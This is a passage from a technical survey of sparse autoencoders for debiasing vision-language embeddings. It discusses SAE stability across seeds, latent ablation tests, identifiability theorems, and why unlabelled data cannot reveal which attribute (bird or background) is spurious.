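Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* reports the reverse on DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. With about 32 active latents, the paper's main consistency score was 0.90 for TopK, 0.83 for BatchTopK, 0.79 for plain ReLU SAEs and 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs. The type of SAE therefore affects stability, but the most stable type may differ between models.

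### A proposed remedy and a test by ablation

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured a stability of only about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2. They proposed making each decoder direction a weighted average of real data points, with positive weights that add up to one. This keeps every direction within the range of the data, so separate runs can differ less. A relaxed version allows small deviations. They reported much more stable dictionaries.

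But their runs all started with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested whether this explained the result. Here are their figures for DINOv2, where the distance is one minus the stability and $R^2$ is the share of variance explained:

| SAE | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
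| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

When runs started from the same dictionary, the ordinary TopK SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the data better. On Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts, and these became similar to each other more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs did. The DINOv2 test used only photographs of rabbits and one training configuration, but the objection is still convincing because two runs that start from the same dictionary can agree at the end without having discovered anything independently.

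Latents with similar directions also don't always have similar effects when ablated. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) separately ablated a latent and its partner from another run inside an image encoder, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Pass rates were 12% at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% at a late layer of SigLIP and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

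Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried to replace each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs with poorly matching directions, and the replacement worked for at most 11 of them. For the rest, the second SAE apparently had no equivalent, even spread over many latents. These tests used inner layers, so the percentages may not hold for CLIP's final embedding.

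Anyone removing an attribute from CLIP embeddings could train several SAEs and trust a latent more if ablating the matching latent in each of the others has the same effect. This would guard against results peculiar to one training run, but not against latents that merge two attributes. If birds and water almost always occur together in the training images, the training objective favors merging them into one latent in every run.

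### Image latents and text latents

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their SAEs on both images and captions, and measured how much of each latent's activation came from images:

$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\operatorname{avg}_{images} z_j}{\operatorname{avg}_{images} z_j + \operatorname{avg}_{texts} z_j}$$

In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1, so they were active almost only for texts or almost only for images. Weighting the latents by their activation made this split clearer.

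Many of their directions still separate images from texts poorly, especially in CLIP. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the activation function. Suppose a latent is active only at scores of 0.30 or higher, and captions about water score 0.32 while photographs of water score 0.28. The latent is then active only for the captions, although its direction represents water almost equally well in both.

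In an SAE trained on both, the latents that respond to the word "water" may therefore be different from those that respond to a lake. A method that found the first set from prompts and ablated it could leave every photograph unchanged. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a bridge score to connect the two kinds. For an image latent $i$ and a text latent $j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \operatorname{avg}\left(z_i^{image}\, z_j^{text}\right)\, d_i^\top d_j$$

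where the average is over images and their own captions. In one of their examples, an image latent for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text latents from related captions. This could name image latents more reliably than the nearest single word, but it needs captioned images, and Papadimitriou and colleagues didn't test it as a naming method.

### Negative results on usefulness

Some researchers doubt that SAEs are worth using even when the latents are good. Most of their evidence comes from language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary linear probes. According to Chanin and colleagues, the paper showed that the SAEs did worse on both familiar and new kinds of data, even with very few training examples. Bărbălau and colleagues report that it also found no consistent advantage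 from adding SAE probes to a simulated practitioner's tools.

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. According to Bărbălau and colleagues, SAEs again did worse than linear probes. The DeepMind team announced in the report's title that it was "deprioritising" SAE research.

These results are not very surprising. An SAE computes its latents from the original vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, and they may lose some. An SAE can help a classifier only by making the information easier to learn from a few examples.

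Bărbălau and colleagues also cite a study by Farrell and colleagues on making language models forget a topic, which found that setting single latents to zero was ineffective. Changing several at once worked, but with side effects at least as large as those of existing methods. Ablating gender latents in CLIP had a similar side effect, leaving the search close to chance for the worst-performing group.

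*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the reply by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, someone with gender labels should train a probe, while SAEs are better suited to finding attributes that nobody has named, as DIAL+ and ConceptScope try to do.

The evidence on CLIP only partly supports this division. CLIP's own text search detected known scene attributes better than SAE latents did, but S&P TopK removed gender more successfully than a linear classifier did. Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 results also suggest that some of the poor steering results in language models came from choosing the wrong latents. The negative results are a good reason to compare every SAE method with a simple probe or text projection, but they don't settle how well SAEs work for CLIP.

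### What the reconstruction leaves out

An attribute can also be present in the embedding $e$ but missing from the reconstruction $\hat e$. It then lies in the remainder, $e - \hat e$, and none of these methods can find it because no latent represents it. A small reconstruction error doesn't rule this out, because the error is averaged over all images and a rare attribute contributes little to it.

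Suppose a colored patch appears in 1% of images and adds 0.3 to the embedding along its own direction. It contributes a variance of $0.3^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0009$. Photographs with an average cosine of about 0.3 have a total variance of about 0.7, so the patch makes up 0.13% of the total. Even an SAE that leaves only 0.7% of the variance unexplained, like the sparser one of Zaigrajew and colleagues, could miss the patch completely, and the patch would account for less than a fifth of its error.

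Such a patch could still determine a prediction. If the difference between two class prompts has a component of 0.1 along the patch direction, the patch shifts the difference between the image's cosine similarities to the two prompts by 0.03. With a temperature of 0.01, this raises the probability of one class from 50% to 95%.

What happens to the remainder depends on the method. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, change the latents, decode them to get $\hat e_{new}$, and add the remainder back:

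$$e' = \hat e_{new} + (e - \hat e)$$

Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited reconstruction, $\hat e_{new}$, preserves details of the bird that the SAE can't rebuild, but also any information about water in that error. Using $\hat e_{new}$ alone discards both, so an improvement in worst-group accuracy could come partly from dropping the error rather than from removing latents.

Classifying the plain reconstructions would reveal this without attribute labels, but the DIAL paper doesn't include that control. The images whose predictions change may show which attribute the dictionary lacks.

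## Why unlabelled data cannot say which attribute is spurious

Suppose an SAE has none of these faults. It reconstructs every embedding exactly and has one latent for the bird and one for the background. Someone still has to decide which latent to remove, and they can't determine that from the images alone.

### Two users with the same photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs: 475 of waterbirds on water, 475 of landbirds on land, 25 of waterbirds on land and 25 of landbirds on water. The type of bird matches the background in 95% of them. Anna wants to sort the photographs by type of bird and Ben wants to sort them by background, so the background is spurious for Anna and the type of bird is spurious for Ben.

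A program removes one of the two attributes, and each user then classifies by whichever attribute remains. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy:

| Program removes | Anna (birds) | Ben (habitats) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% / 100% | 95% / 0% |
| Bird | 95% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The program gets the same embeddings from Anna as from Ben. If it uses nothing else, it has to give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the program removes the background with probability $p$, it fails Anna with probability $1 - p$ and Ben with probability $p$, so the two failure probabilities add up to 1 however many photographs it gets.

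Real photographs are less symmetrical, because the background usually fills more of the picture than the bird. A program that always removed whatever covers the larger area would work for Anna. The same program would fail for Ben, because the background usually fills more of his photographs too.

### Separating the attributes

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee even the earlier step of separating bird from background. In a disentangled representation, each entry follows one underlying factor. The theorem assumes at least two statistically independent factors with a probability density, which continuous quantities usually have. For any such factors $z$, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors $f(z)$ so that every new factor depends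 on every old one, but $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

For example, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new factors are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A program given only images can't determine which pair of factors produced them, so if it separates one pair, it mixes up the other.

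This holds even with unlimited data. However, the theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favors one solution. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Anna and Ben's photographs, because bird and background are correlated in them, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.

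Sparsity is one such structure. If most images have only one of two attributes, their codes look like $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. The mixing above turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$, which takes two active latents instead of one, so training an SAE for sparsity favors the original pair. Factors that are often exactly zero also have no density, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparse data determine the dictionary. Every data point must be a sum of at most $k$ of $m$ directions, and no two codes with at most $k$ active latents may give the same vector. The data must also include enough examples of every combination of $k$ latents, and $k + 1$ randomly drawn examples of each are sufficient. Under these conditions, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with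 $k$ active latents finds the original directions, apart from their order and scale.

With four latents and two active at a time, this takes $3 \times \binom{4}{2} = 18$ examples. With 6,144 latents and 20 active at a time, it takes about $5 \times 10^{58}$. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, again if the codes are diverse enough. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the standard version of the condition on the directions is NP-hard to compute, so checking it is impractical for large dictionaries.

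*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaces this condition with one measurable on a trained SAE. The paper also assumes that no two latents always occur together. Anna and Ben's photographs satisfy this assumption because of the 50 exceptions, but an SAE may still merge the two attributes, as the last section showed.

These theorems recover the directions but not their order, so even a perfect dictionary is only a list. Anna and Ben get the same list, and nothing in it marks an entry as spurious, so they can't use it alone to decide what to remove.

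### Why class labels may not be enough

Class labels would distinguish Anna from Ben, but even they don't always identify the spurious attribute. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) studies datasets that pool images from several environments, such as different places or years, without recording which environment each image came from. It defines core attributes as the direct causes of the label, so a core attribute predicts the label equally well in every environment, while a spurious one may not.

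Here is their main example, retold with birds. In the pooled data, the label agrees with the attributes as follows:

| Label agrees with | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Bird and background | 63.75% |
| Bird only | 11.25% |
| Background only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two histories could have produced these numbers. In one, people labelled the bird and got 75% right everywhere, while the background matched the label in 80% of images from one place and 90% from another. In the other, people labelled the habitat and got 85% right everywhere, while the bird matched the label in 80% of images from one place and 70% from the other. The pooled data are identical, but the background is spurious in the first history and the bird is spurious in the second. We could tell which history was true if we knew where each image came from.

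Lin and colleagues proved that, for any pooled data of this kind, a different set of core attributes, including at least one that is actually spurious, could have produced the same images and labels. Images without labels provide even less information about which attributes are spurious.

They also tested this on two sets of colored handwritten digits. In both training sets, color agrees with the label more often than shape does, but the core attribute is shape in one and color in the other. In the test sets, the spurious attribute agrees with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL and LfF guess what is spurious from an ordinary classifier's behavior, while IRM is given the true environments.

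| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, color is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the ordinary classifier relied mainly on the spurious attribute. The classifier relied on color whether or not color was spurious, so EIIL did well when it was and failed when it wasn't.

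Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers the environments from extra information about each image, such as its date or location. This information must not help predict the label once the core attributes are known, and the link between each spurious attribute and the label must vary with the information. When they classified land cover from satellite data and tested on Africa, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy using location and 62.5% using climate data. They attribute the lower accuracy to climate helping to predict land cover directly.

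On CelebA, with smiling as the class and gender as the spurious attribute, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one extra annotation per image, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. The annotations were human labels for attributes such as "young" and "eyeglasses", so this version of ZIN still needs people to label the images, though not for gender.

### What breaks the tie in practice

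The methods in the earlier sections get around the problem by using something besides the images, and each kind of extra input can mislead.

Class prompts are the easiest way to specify the target attribute. Anna types "waterbird" and "landbird", and Ben types "lake" and "forest", so a method like DIAL+ gets different input from each. But a prompt can also match the spurious attribute. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) classified cars as "urban" or "country" types, and a city street matches the word "urban" whatever car is on it. They were able to avoid this by using words like "sedan" and "pickup" instead because they already knew that the background was spurious.

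DIAL avoids this problem by requiring the user to name the spurious attribute. But this can fail when the named attribute overlaps with the class. For example, if a user sorts portraits by whether the person has a beard and names gender as spurious, removing gender would also remove much of the evidence for beards.

Very few class labels are enough to show which attribute is spurious, provided they contain no errors. If Anna labels even one landbird on water as "landbird", her classes follow the bird, not the background. If she labels photographs at random, 59 labels give her a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 exceptions. But if every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, her labels would fit both attributes equally well. Labels also mislead if the people who made them called every distant bird a waterbird because they saw a lake. ConceptScope also uses class labels,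 but it relies on CLIP to judge which attributes a class needs.

Other methods rely on the affected images being a minority or lying far from the centroid of their class. In Anna and Ben's photographs, the 50 exceptions could well stand out. But they are the same 50 for both users, so they show only that bird and background don't always match, not which of the two is spurious. An image can also stand out because of the bird itself. A penguin on ice may lie far from the average waterbird, and removing whatever sets it apart could remove part of the bird. And in the Waterbirds test set, bird and background are mismatched in half of the images, so the affected images needn't be a minority.

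A person can look at the latents and decide which attributes are spurious, but can judge only from what the images show. If a latent merges gulls with the sea and its top images all show gulls over the sea, the person may take it for a gull latent and keep both attributes. The right decision also depends on the purpose. An app for birdwatchers might reasonably use habitat, since birdwatchers use it to identify distant birds, but a program that looks for ducks on farmland should not.

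### Inferring groups from a classifier's mistakes

Some recent methods look for the affected groups without an SAE or attribute labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on class labels for only one to three passes over the data. For each class, the method sends the images the classifier gets right to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch. It then trains a separate output for each branch, and can repeat the split. The result is a neural classification tree (NCT).

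The method assumes that a classifier learns the spurious attribute first. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images in which the spurious attribute agrees with the class, and let the early classifier follow that attribute except in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The share of its errors that come from the rare groups is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

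With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, it falls to 32%, so the hard branches would contain mostly ordinary images.

In the experiments, the hard branch for landbirds received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, while the easy branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land. The separation is good, but landbirds on land are 19 times as common in the training set, so at those rates the hard branch would hold about 150 landbirds on water and up to 270 on land.

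The next table gives worst-group accuracy. GEORGE clusters a classifier's internal representations, and ExMap clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influence the classifier. DFR retrains the last layer on validation images balanced by group. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains a model to minimize the loss on its worst-performing group.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
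|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

NCT and ExMap perform nearly as well as the methods that use group labels. Garg and colleagues call them unsupervised, but both methods use class labels and ResNet-50 classifiers trained for the task, so their results are not comparable with DIAL's zero-shot results. The spurious attribute is also easy to learn on both datasets, so these tests favor the assumption. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails to isolate rare groups that are easy to learn.

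Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also avoid SAEs, but they need attribute labels. They compare the classifier under study with an attribute predictor and with a reference classifier trained on data balanced by the attribute. For each image, they map the regions where the classifier agrees with the attribute predictor in ways the reference doesn't explain, and then they cluster these maps. The method can show where a known shortcut acts. Waterbirds and four other datasets each contained several recurring patterns with different error rates, and an average over the whole dataset could hide these differences.

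### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Anna and Ben had only two attributes to choose between. With more, removing a truly spurious attribute can still make the results worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that when there are several shortcuts, reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on others. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows an urban or country type of car. The two spurious attributes are the background, which is also urban or country, and an object next to the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

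This can happen even without retraining, because one shortcut may have been cancelling another. Suppose the car adds 0.10 to the margin for the right class, and the background and the object each add 0.15 if they agree with the class and subtract 0.15 if they don't. A positive margin means a correct answer.

| Background | Object | Margin | Margin without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 0.40 | 0.25 |
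| Agrees | Conflicts | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Conflicts | Agrees | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Before the edit, the classifier misclassifies only images with both conflicts. Afterwards, it misclassifies every image with a conflicting object. If the four cases are equally common, average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Someone who checked only the background would find that accuracy no longer depends on it and might count the edit as a success.

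Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available vision-language models, without any debiasing, on data with one and with two spurious attributes. They compared accuracy on ImageNet with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. The first two rows below are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The last row is the average change, in percentage points, over 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder's backbone increased.

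| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Larger encoder | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models do better on ImageNet but not reliably better on UrbanCars. The average drop of 4.2 points is only weak evidence that larger models do worse there, because 12 of the changes were gains and 13 were losses, ranging from a 48-point loss to a 35-point gain. The correlation of 0.05 also rose to 0.19 when Sarridis and colleagues used a larger set of prompts.

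They found that model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and object both matched the class, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. They attribute this to larger models getting better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the class.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute a gap of 25 points on UrbanCars to data curation alone. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. But DFNDR-2B also uses dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is curated but not reinforced, averaged 62.8%, and those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7%. Curation may help, but these averages also mix different kinds of models.

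Three models within two points of each other on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Choosing a different model could therefore matter as much as debiasing one. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor basis for that choice because its correlation with worst-group accuracy is only 0.27, and measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

### Choosing settings without labels

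The same problem affects the settings of a debiasing method. A program whose only setting is the index of the latent it removes can run without labels. But if Anna and Ben each tune that setting for worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, Anna's copy will remove the background and Ben's will remove the bird. All the information about which attribute is spurious comes from the tuning.

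Methods that train without group labels commonly still use them for validation. Garg and colleagues list four such methods, including EIIL and DFR. Their own method, NCT, uses class labels instead of group labels to choose settings, and DIAL uses the attribute's name. DIAL+ uses the number of flagged images, which can fall whether the method removes the background or the bird.

Locatello and colleagues studied more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, an older kind of network that people hoped would separate factors, and looked for a way to choose settings without labels. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear pattern that would identify the good models. The training objective explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength of its penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random start. These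 results may not carry over to SAEs, which are a different kind of network.

They also tried using labels to choose settings on one dataset, then reusing those settings elsewhere. These settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset with a new random start, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. When the measure of separation changed as well, the figure was 54.9%, barely better than chance.

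Garg and colleagues had more success with a substitute for worst-group accuracy. They treat the branches of their tree as groups and use the lowest accuracy among them, which requires class labels but no group labels. Over the course of training, the substitute's rank correlation with the true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA and 0.71 on the ISIC skin lesions. It was only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits where the rare group was easy to learn, because the branches did not match the groups well. The method's worst-group accuracy on the digits was still high at 93.7%, but ordinary training reached 93.9%. Someone with a new dataset would need group labels to know how far to trust the substitute.
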